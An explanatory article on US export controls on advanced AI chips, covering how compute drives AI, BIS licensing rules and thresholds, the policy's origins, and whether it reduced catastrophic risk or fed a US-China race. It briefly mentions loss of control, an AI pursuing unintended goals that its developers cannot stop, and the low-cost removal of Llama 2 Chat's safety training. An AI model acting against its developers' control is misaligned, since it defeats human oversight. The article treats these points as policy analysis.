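# US export controls on advanced AI chips: did they reduce catastrophic risk or feed the race?

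## What are chip export controls, and why do chips matter to AI risk?

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get a government's permission before they send certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to restrict sales to China of the specialised chips used to train and run advanced artificial intelligence. Officials justified the rules mainly by military and economic competition. Some people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe backed the rules because chips are the one ingredient of advanced AI that a government can physically withhold. People still dispute whether withholding chips from one country makes people safer.

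### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, which a computer combines with an input (a question, an image, some code) to produce an output. In training, the computer works through an enormous body of data, repeatedly comparing the model's outputs with the right ones and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. This involves simple multiplications and additions, and huge numbers of them can be done at once. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first developed to draw computer graphics, do this kind of parallel arithmetic well. Researchers adopted them for AI around 2010 to 2012, and chip firms now design versions for data centres.

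Simple arithmetic shows why developers need so many. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, take GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, to have needed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, peaks at 990 trillion operations a second, and they assume that a training run uses about 30% of that. On a single H100, then, the time needed is

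2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (0.3 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ per second) ≈ 6.7 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

or about 2,100 years. Leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that OpenAI spread the work over some 25,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for 90 to 100 days. The figures fit together: an A100 does about a third of the work of an H100, so 25,000 of them would need roughly three months.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power, or compute, used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knew of by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 25 times as many operations as GPT-4's.

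Thousands of chips help only if they can exchange results quickly. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, point to how fast data moves between a chip's memory and its processor, and between chips. A chip with slow memory or slow links spends much of its time waiting for data. Nvidia's link carries up to 900 gigabytes a second per chip, compared with 64 for a common standard.

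Developers also need chips for inference, which means running the finished model. One copy may need only a few chips, but a service with hundreds of millions of users needs many copies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five developers it tracks (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) each had the equivalent of about 0.6 to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. OpenAI split its compute that year about evenly between inference and research, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer short of chips might therefore still manage one big training run but lack the capacity to try out new methods or serve its customers.

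### How the licensing system works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. These cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS lists the sensitive ones in the Commerce Control List and gives each a code. Advanced AI chips fall under code 3A090, which BIS defines using performance thresholds that it has revised several times. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item, the country, the buyer and the intended use.

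A licence requirement still allows the exports that BIS approves, so its effect depends largely on how BIS reviews applications. BIS (2023) set several review policies in one rule. Officials apply a presumption of approval to most of the destinations the rule covered. They apply a presumption of denial, which the applicant has to overcome, to China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. They review applications for certain items case by case.

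BIS can open or close a trade by changing how it reviews license applications, without changing the list of controlled goods. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. These include independent testing in a US laboratory, according to a law firm's summary, Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The change covers only exports from the United States, so the same chips shipped from a third country still face a presumption of denial.

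Other controls apply to particular buyers. The Entity List names foreign organisations and people that US officials reasonably believe are involved in activities against American security or foreign policy interests, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. Sellers need a licence to supply them with many goods that would not otherwise require one. Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones, network equipment and AI chips, is the best-known entry. The list has gaps, though. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes Chinese firms that restructured to get around their listings, and notes that unlisted firms could still buy American chipmaking tools.

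Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so a law that covered only exports from the United States would miss them. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to a foreign-made AI chip if two conditions are met, according to BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*. First, the chip must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Second, the seller must know that the chip is going to a covered country, or to a company anywhere with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed state.

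This kind of rule can apply even to foreign-made products shipped from outside the United States. In a settlement that BIS (2026) announced in June, the German engineering company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for shipping such products to Huawei and its affiliates without a US licence between 2020 and 2024. The products were sensors and automotive software worth about $72 million.

Even so, a control on shipments does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre, because the chips never enter China. A rule on such remote access took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

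### The supply chain that makes control possible

AI chips are better suited to export controls than most goods because a small number of companies design and make most of them. American firms design most of the world's AI chips. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design above 90% in early 2024, and its main American rival is AMD. These companies own no leading-edge factories. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. In 2020 it held about 90% of the contract manufacturing market for chips with the smallest features, and Samsung of South Korea held the rest.

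TSMC in turn depends on machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. The Dutch government blocks exports of these machines to China. According to *Balancing the Ledger*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, this should in principle prevent China from making the two most advanced generations of chips.

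AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Its main suppliers are the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung. BIS used the foreign direct product rule when it restricted this memory in December 2024. The Congressional Research Service explains that this extended the controls to South Korean firms operating in China.

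The US government controls some chokepoints in the chip supply chain directly and influences the others through allied governments or the American technology used in foreign factories. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so officials can restrict them while leaving phones, cars and nearly all other electronics alone. But this leverage will last only as long as the supply chain stays concentrated. China already makes AI chips, though in smaller numbers and at higher cost, and wants to stop depending on foreign ones.

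### Catastrophic risk and race dynamics

Catastrophic risk here means the chance that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Such a catastrophe could come from misuse, for example if a model helped someone design a pathogen. It could also come from loss of control, in which a capable AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and they cannot stop it. War could cause one too, including a war that a state starts because it fears a rival's AI.

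*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) uses a broader definition. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned of human extinction from AI. The paper counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it can do catastrophic harm directly, if it can substantially help build a model that does, or if someone could modify it into either. Under this definition, a model that only speeds up AI research may already qualify.

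Race dynamics are the pressure on rival developers or states to move faster and take fewer precautions because each fears losing to the other. Two governments might both prefer a year of careful testing, yet each might refuse to begin it alone. Barnett argues that a state that slows down on its own risks falling behind, so lasting restraint of almost any kind requires each side to verify what the other is doing. A developer in a hurry is also more likely to skip the test that would have revealed a dangerous capability.

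### The case for governing compute

AI developers need algorithms, data, compute and skilled people. The argument for compute governance is that a government can get a grip on compute far more easily than on the rest. Sastry and colleagues rated each input, and the trained model that results, on four properties:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
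| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These are informed people's judgements rather than measurements, but the reasons behind them are concrete. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and sits in a large building that needs permits and a power supply. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, while anyone who has downloaded a published algorithm can easily copy it. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Detection also has limits, because an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite pictures don't show what the computers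 inside are doing.

Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but that a cluster of only a few can then run it. The weights of the largest openly released models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A government's best opportunity to stop a dangerous model is therefore before the training run, while the developer still needs so many chips.

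None of this shows that withholding chips from one country lowers the risk. Sastry and colleagues cite the US export controls as proof that governments already govern compute, but say they are not calling the policy wise or effective. The regime Barnett has in mind would cap training runs in every participating country and let rivals check each other. Export controls determine who may have chips, but they do not limit training inside the United States or require safety tests.

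*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that compute-centred governance persists because it fits the numerical thresholds and shipment licences that agencies already used, and that the resulting policy has predictable blind spots. The criticism has some merit, because training compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do and a rougher one for how much harm it could cause.

### The limit: efficiency

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) uses a rate of about threefold a year, and Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. If a training run needs 25,000 chips today, then at threefold a year an equally capable model would need about 2,800 of the same chips in two years and about 100 in five. At sixtyfold a year, it would need about seven in two years.

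Developers can also get capable models with less training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists two methods: distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and extra computation when a model is used, which raises its abilities without further training. Fine-tuning, a short round of additional training, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Sastry and colleagues mention researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

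Defenders of compute governance reply that efficiency gains help everyone, and let those with the most chips move further ahead. If the best models keep needing more compute, control over chips still affects who builds them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that developers with more compute can use their stronger models to prepare defences before weaker actors catch up. Finding efficiencies also takes compute, because researchers have to run experiments, so a country short of chips may find fewer of them, though it can still read what others publish.

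This reply is strong if the concern is who leads in AI, but much weaker against dangers that appear at a fixed level of capability. A model that can help design a pathogen can still do so after the frontier has moved on, and each year more people can afford to train such a model. Chip controls can delay that kind of danger, but how much the delay helps depends on what governments and developers do with the time.

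### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that the controls improved safety. With fewer chips, Chinese developers would reach dangerous capabilities later. American developers would have a longer lead, giving them time to test their models before release, and the US government would have something to offer in a negotiation. Any of these steps could fail. The lead might not grow, and companies with a lead might use it to go faster instead of testing more.

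The rival hypothesis is that the controls fed the race. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that denying China chips gives it more reason to build its own supply chain. A separate supply chain would eventually remove the chokepoint on which compute governance depends. Beijing may also take the rules as proof of hostility, and American companies and officials may come to think they must protect their lead however fast they have to move. Sastry and colleagues also noted the counterargument that China was working towards independence well before October 2022. To the extent that it was, the controls did not cause the race, though they may have quickened it.

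Both hypotheses could be partly right, because the same rule could delay Chinese AI by some months and worsen US-China relations for a decade. Weighing them requires knowing how much compute the controls denied China, whether Chinese models fell further behind, what American developers did with any lead, and how the two governments behaved. All of this then has to be compared with a guess at what would have happened without the controls.

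## Why did Washington adopt the controls?

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Officials cited military and human rights concerns, and the White House had just said it wanted the largest technological lead possible. By then, a foundation worried about AI catastrophe had funded some of the most detailed public research on how such controls could work, and a few of the researchers had taken jobs in the White House. People still dispute how much they influenced the decision.

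### The reasons BIS gave

In its 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, BIS listed what it believed China was doing with advanced chips and supercomputers. According to BIS, China's military used them to speed up decisions, plan logistics and improve autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and its weapons designers used them for calculations on nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. BIS also said that the authorities used AI tools to track citizens "without regard for basic human rights", and that China had announced its intention to lead the world in AI by 2030.

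To support the controls on chipmaking equipment, BIS cited a 2021 US intelligence assessment that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. The agency considered these controls so urgent that it imposed them immediately and invited public comment afterwards.

BIS also explained why it no longer relied on controls aimed at military buyers. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, the Chinese government works to remove barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces. BIS argued that this made it harder to tell which goods would end up in weapons programmes. Some of its older controls applied only when Americans knew they were contributing to a forbidden use, so they covered less than BIS wanted.

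Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, said in the agency's announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), that his "north star" was to protect national security and keep sensitive technologies with military applications from China's military, intelligence and security services.

Of these reasons, nuclear weapons come closest to catastrophic risk, but BIS was worried that a rival state would use computers to design better weapons. None of the reasons in the rule's background section concerns AI accidents or loss of control. Some officials may still have had these risks in mind, because BIS's legal powers cover national security and foreign policy, which gave its lawyers good reason to describe the rule in those terms.

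### Sullivan and the largest possible lead

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had set out a broader aim three weeks earlier, in a speech published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said the United States had for years used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. He thought this no longer suited the times and wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies, including the most advanced chips.

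While Washington wanted a fixed gap, it could let exporters sell better chips as US technology improved. Once it wanted the largest possible gap, it had no reason to raise the limit, so the gap could widen every year.

Sullivan also drew a lesson from the sanctions on Russia earlier that year, which he said had forced its military to use chips from dishwashers. He concluded that export controls could not only prevent harm but also hurt adversaries and, over time, weaken them on the battlefield. He named AI as one of the computing technologies that mattered most, but did not mention AI accidents or loss of control.

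At a Brookings Institution event on September 30, *Global China* (2022), Tarun Chhabra said the United States needed to "try to extend absolute advantage". Chhabra was the senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, which advises the president. He said officials choosing what to restrict looked for technologies that China would need years to reproduce, and saw no point in a control that would just hand an American firm's sales to a foreign competitor. His main example was chipmaking equipment. Researchers on compute governance had singled out chips for similar reasons, so officials could accept their analysis without sharing the researchers' fears.

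Outside observers connected Sullivan's speech with the rule. The law firm Covington wrote in *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) that he had previewed the administration's new approach to "technology containment". CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* also begins its account of the controls with his call for a large lead.

Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, argues more specifically that "the real cause" was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI (quoted in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*, 2026). By 2022 many experts believed in scaling laws, which hold that language models improve predictably as developers add data, parameters and compute. According to Miller, this led the administration to target China's access to AI chips in particular.

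If Miller is right, the Council had accepted the central premise of compute governance. But people can accept that premise for different reasons. A safety researcher may want fewer chips in the world's data centres because powerful AI could be dangerous, while a defence official may want to keep the chips at home because it could be useful. The words Brookings quotes do not attribute any fear of catastrophe to the Council. The same commentary links hopes of reaching superintelligence first to the later rules of 2023 and January 2025. Talk of such hopes became common only after OpenAI released ChatGPT, nearly two months after the October rule.

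Sullivan said in 2025 on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the "original impetus" for the controls was to avoid giving a serious competitor something it could turn into a national security advantage. Large language models then changed how officials thought about what to restrict. When the conversation turned to existential questions such as runaway superintelligence, he called them "too imponderable at the moment" and said he concentrated on security, the economy and society. He added that he took them seriously but felt less equipped to answer them.

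Sullivan was defending his own policy almost three years after the original controls, and his priorities in 2025 may have differed from those in 2022. Still, he did not claim a safety motive for those controls, even though one would have appealed to his host, who had said that he took existential risk more seriously than Sullivan did.

### CSET and the foundation behind it

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University. Its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a foundation that funds global health and work on catastrophic risks, among other causes. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the founding grant of $55 million over five years, announced it in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019). Including later grants, CSET put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million.

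The foundation gave its reasons in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019). It thought that some of the most important risks from advanced AI were accidents and what it called emergent effects, such as arms races, or a state striking first because it feared losing its weapons. It thought good advice to policymakers could reduce both. It believed that national security officials often focused too much on technological superiority, and warned that "the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority could make such risks much worse". Less than four years later, Sullivan called for the largest possible lead in chips, which is close to what the foundation had warned about.

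CSET's founding director was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy described him as unusually attentive to the risks of new technologies. Matheny worked on technology and national security in the White House in 2021 and 2022. Saif Khan, who wrote or co-wrote most of CSET's early papers on chip controls, joined the National Security Council in April 2021. Chhabra was also connected to CSET, whose website lists him as a co-author of a February 2020 report that urged the United States to work with its allies on AI.

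So one of CSET's authors on chip controls worked for the body where Miller says the decision was made. His arguments there are not public. A White House that wanted chip controls would have had good reason to hire someone who understood them, so his appointment may have been as much a result of the policy as a cause of it.

The idea also reached the government through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it, and Matheny was a commissioner. According to the law firm MassPoint, the commission recommended controls to protect American and allied advantages in AI hardware, especially chipmaking equipment. It wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in microelectronics. This goal of a minimum lead belonged to the older approach that Sullivan abandoned.

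### What the researchers recommended

CSET's early papers on the subject recommended keeping China dependent on foreign chips by stopping it from making advanced chips while continuing to sell it most of the ones it wanted.

*Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019) identified photolithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, as a key constraint on Chinese manufacturing. In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) compared controls on software, algorithms, data, chips and chipmaking equipment. He concluded that equipment was a highly effective target, but that broad controls on chips would probably backfire at that stage by pushing China to build its own industry.

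Flynn supported this with a case from the previous decade. When export controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for the Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight, its builders used Chinese ones. The machine became the fastest in the world and remained so for two years, while the Chinese chip industry gained experience, as well as income that would otherwise have gone to Intel.

Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, estimated what controls on chipmaking equipment could achieve. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands held over 90% of the world market for this equipment. If they stopped selling China the more advanced tools, its share of world chipmaking capacity, weighted by quality, would fall from 3% to 0.2% as its existing machines wore out. The democracies could then sell China chips for peaceful commercial purposes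 and refuse them to its military and surveillance agencies.

In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021), Khan again advised broadly allowing commercial chip sales. He warned that if China could make its own advanced chips, it might use them in destabilising ways, such as starting arms races. He wrote that if democracies controlled production, they could make sure the technologies built on these chips were developed "safely and ethically". He also listed controls on access to cloud computing as an option, nearly six years before the remote-access rule of November 2026.

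Apart from such remarks, the arguments in these papers mostly concern nuclear weapons, military AI and surveillance, as BIS's did in 2022. Officials may have taken these arguments from CSET, but it is at least as likely that CSET wrote for security officials in terms they already used.

BIS followed only some of this advice. It restricted chipmaking equipment but concentrated on factories making fairly advanced chips (for logic chips, 16 or 14 nanometres and below), while Khan and Flynn had wanted to deny China lithography machines able to make transistors of 45 nanometres or smaller. On AI chips it was much stricter than they had proposed, reviewing most applications under a presumption of denial, including those for ordinary commercial buyers. It also imposed the chip and equipment controls together, whereas Flynn had wanted the equipment controls in place before anyone considered broader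 limits on chips.

A study CSET published in June 2022 may help explain why officials went further. Its researchers identified 97 different AI chips in the Chinese military's public purchasing records, and according to CSET nearly all were designed by four American companies. They found no contracts for Chinese-designed AI chips, and noted that American suppliers might not know where their products were going. If the military could buy chips this easily despite the existing limits, the plan to sell to companies but not the military looked hard to enforce. Sullivan also argued on The Cognitive Revolution that the United States could not reliably approve chips for one purpose and forbid them for another, because Chinese technology companies have close ties to the military.

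### The charge of pushing a new cold war

The socialist magazine Jacobin took a much darker view of CSET's role. Its article *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) described longtermists as "key players" in Biden's decision to impose the controls. Longtermists hold that improving the distant future is a leading moral priority, and many therefore worry about human extinction. Jacobin followed this with *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024). Effective altruism is a related movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The second article said there was every indication that CSET had "carefully directed" the controls, because senior White House figures had previously worked at CSET and written there about using export controls against Chinese AI.

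The careers and publications are real, and they show that these people had access and a view, but they don't show that these people "carefully directed" the policy. Anyone who believes they did has to explain why they would direct a rule that denied China the commercial chip sales their own papers had recommended. They may have changed their minds once in government, or other officials may have overruled them.

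In an Effective Altruism Forum thread about the 2023 article, one commenter agreed that CSET was a major contributor to the controls and found the added tension with China "fairly concerning", but rejected the article's claims that the controls had wrecked supply chains and failed to hold back Chinese AI. The commenter thought that whether CSET's contribution looked good or bad beforehand probably depended on one's view of existential risk from AI.

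Other defenders reply that CSET's researchers were generally against escalation. They say that in its early years CSET spent much effort correcting exaggerated American beliefs about Chinese AI, partly because such beliefs could feed an arms race. Some of them also saw it as an advantage that export controls, unlike ordinary AI competition, would set China back without directly speeding up American AI. Critics within the same movement regard the controls as a central example of hostility towards China, and say that many people in AI policy did want the United States to establish an overwhelming lead.

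Both sides can find support in the papers. Carrick Flynn's CSET author page describes one of his articles as a case for narrow controls that would preserve trade between the two countries. But Khan and Flynn expected their equipment controls to end China's hope of competing in advanced chips for the foreseeable future. A Chinese official could hardly have seen that as friendly, even with an offer of commercial chips. Khan and Flynn seem to have wanted both lasting American leverage over Chinese technology and fairly normal trade, and they may have underestimated how much seeking that leverage would damage trade.

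### Was this a policy about AI risk?

The October 2022 rule turned concern about AI risk into policy only in a loose sense. That description conflates three claims: that people with this concern supplied the analysis, that officials shared the concern, and that the concern determined the rule.

There is good evidence that people concerned about AI catastrophe supplied analysis. A foundation with that concern funded CSET to inform policy, and CSET's researchers worked out in detail which parts of the supply chain China could not replace. Matheny argued for joint controls on chipmaking equipment before Congress in 2020. But they were not the only source of the idea. The Dutch government had already declined to renew ASML's licence to ship its most advanced lithography machines to China when Khan and Flynn wrote.

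It is much less clear whether the officials who made the decision shared the concern. Matheny did, and he worked in the White House while the policy was being developed. Sullivan said in 2025 that demonstrations of AI systems early in his time in office had made an impression on him, and the administration later opened talks with China about AI risk. But in September and October 2022, Sullivan, Estevez and BIS all explained the policy in terms of military power, surveillance or technological leadership. Officials who feared losing control of AI would also have had reason to worry about American developers, but the rule did not restrict what those developers could train.

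Nothing public shows that concern about an AI catastrophe determined the rule, and the history of the controls suggests that it didn't. According to BIS, the government put four Chinese organisations on the Entity List in February 2015 over supercomputers that it believed were used in nuclear weapons work, almost four years before CSET existed. It added more supercomputing organisations in 2019 and 2021, under presidents of both parties. By 2022 officials had a long-standing worry about Chinese military computing, a new theory that chips drive AI progress, and a recent example in Russia of what technology sanctions might do. They would probably have restricted AI chips in some form even if nobody in Washington had worried about a catastrophe, though perhaps later, or with less idea of which machines to withhold.

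## What did the rules of 2022 to 2024 restrict?

BIS introduced the chip controls in three main steps, in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. The rules used a few numerical thresholds to determine which AI chips a Chinese company could lawfully buy, and Nvidia designed new chips to stay just below them.

### October 2022: arithmetic and links

Under the first rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both limits set by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it worked on, had to come to at least 4,800. It also had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, not counting its memory.

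The formula multiplies a chip's speed by bit length because a chip can usually do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. That way, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. BIS used the highest speed the manufacturer advertised, but left out the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros.

Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, was slightly over BIS's arithmetic limit and exactly at its communication limit. According to Nvidia's specifications, it performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which is 4,992 on BIS's scale, and exchanges 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. BIS had sent Nvidia and AMD notices limiting their exports in late August, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's alert *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), so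 both companies already knew roughly what was coming.

The rule also covered computers containing such chips. If a Chinese company used certain American software to design an advanced AI chip, it now needed a US licence to send the design to a factory outside China for production. BIS explained that Chinese-designed chips had ended up in military use before.

A separate control required sellers to get a licence for a range of less advanced parts if they knew the parts would go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 million billion high-precision operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres) or less. BIS also widened the foreign direct product rule for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek.

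### Chipmaking tools and US persons

China could also make its own AI chips, so BIS restricted the machinery too. It added certain advanced chipmaking machines to the control list. It also required a licence for any item under its jurisdiction, even an ordinary one, if the seller knew that the item would help make advanced chips at a factory in China. "Advanced" meant logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometres or below, working memory (DRAM) of 18 nanometres or below, and flash memory with at least 128 layers.

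BIS applied a presumption of denial to most of these applications, but it reviewed them case by case for factories in China whose owners were headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries. This exception mattered a great deal to Samsung and SK Hynix, which both had large plants in China.

The rules also restricted "US persons", a term that includes American companies, citizens and permanent residents. US persons needed a licence to ship tools to an advanced Chinese chip factory, to help someone else ship them, or to service tools already there, even if the export rules did not otherwise cover the equipment. A Japanese company might therefore be free to ship a machine with no American content to one of these factories, but its American engineers would need a licence to repair it there.

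Commenters on the rule pointed out that some US persons had never lived in the United States, and that others might give up their citizenship to keep working in China. BIS replied in 2023 that it "highly discourages" giving up citizenship, but had no authority over immigration. It also narrowed the control to people who authorise shipments, deliver the goods or service them, and exempted clerical work.

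BIS brought in the equipment controls on October 7, the limits on US persons on October 12 and the chip controls on October 21. When some companies asked for longer notice in future, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key machines and stockpile parts. But the haste caused confusion. Kendler (2022), the BIS official in charge of export administration, had received more than 100 written questions before a public briefing on October 13.

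### The A800 and the H800

Because a chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, Nvidia had to get below just one of them. It slowed the links between chips without reducing their arithmetic speed. In November 2022 it confirmed that it was offering China the A800, a version of the A100 with links that ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The H800 followed in March 2023, with the arithmetic speed of the newer H100 but links cut from 900 gigabytes a second to 400.

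Slower links between chips slow down training, but engineers can reduce the delay by arranging the work so that less data has to move. For jobs that fit on one chip, link speed hardly matters.

The H800 could do about three times as much arithmetic as the older A100. Yet for several months in 2023, a Chinese company could legally buy the H800 while BIS blocked it from buying the A100. By October, BIS had concluded that some chips below its limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the ones it controlled.

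### October 2023: total performance and density

BIS responded by dropping the communication limit from its test for AI chips. (In its published answers to comments it told one commenter that it was keeping this limit, but the new definition of a controlled chip contains no such condition.) It kept the figure of 4,800, gave the arithmetic measure a more precise definition and named it total processing performance, or TPP:

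TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second) × (bit length)

A multiply-accumulate step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers count it as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2. For a typical chip, TPP is therefore the advertised speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length. If a chip has different speeds at different bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

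Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, which covered both the A800 and the H800. But a company could still have built smaller chips and sold customers more of them. To prevent this, BIS added a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The applicable area includes only logic dies made with the three-dimensional transistors found in advanced chips, so memory doesn't count.

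Suppose that Nvidia had divided an A100 into three equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but its performance density would be the same as the original's, about 6. BIS set the thresholds so that a data-centre chip like this would still need a licence:

| TPP | Performance density | What a seller needs for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
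| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Notice to BIS, then up to 25 days' review |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Notice to BIS, then up to 25 days' review |

The figure of 5.92 is the density of a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and a die of about 811 square millimetres, which is close to the size of the A100 and the H100. An A100 divided into four would give chips with a TPP of 1,248, which is below the floor of 1,600, so anyone could export them freely. But a buyer would have to connect four times as many chips, which would cost money and slow the work.

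If BIS objected to a seller's notice, the seller needed a licence. BIS exempted chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres if their TPP was below 4,800. More powerful chips of this kind, such as the fastest gaming cards, could go to China under the same notice procedure.

### More countries, and Chinese companies everywhere

The 2022 chip controls applied to China. In 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to countries it listed for national security concerns, missile proliferation or US arms embargoes, except close partners. The added countries included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS expected to approve applications for most of the added countries. It mainly wanted to see where chips were going, because it feared that buyers there would pass them on to China.

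BIS had also seen reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad. So it required a licence for a sale anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule now covered a Chinese cloud company's data centre in Germany, for example, but not a Chinese customer renting chips from a German company. For customers who develop large AI models on rented computing power, BIS only asked for comments on what further rules it might need.

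Factories that make chips to order may not know how fast a customer's design will run. BIS therefore gave them a rough warning sign they could check, which was more than 50 billion transistors in a product with high-bandwidth memory. If such an order came from China, the factory had to investigate further before shipping.

### Working it out for the A100, H100 and H20

Soon after the October 2023 rule, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. It uses the same large die as the H100 but does far less arithmetic. Nvidia's specifications and the reported die sizes are enough to calculate how each chip compares with the rule's limits.

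The A100 has a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its die measures 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826 ≈ 6.0.

For the H100, TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Its die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,824 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4.

The H20 has a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368. Its die area is the same 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9.

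Using 8-bit speeds gives practically the same TPPs, because each chip then does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. The table adds the A800 and H800, and gives link speeds for the versions with the fastest links.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Licence for China under the 2022 rule? | Under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
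| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

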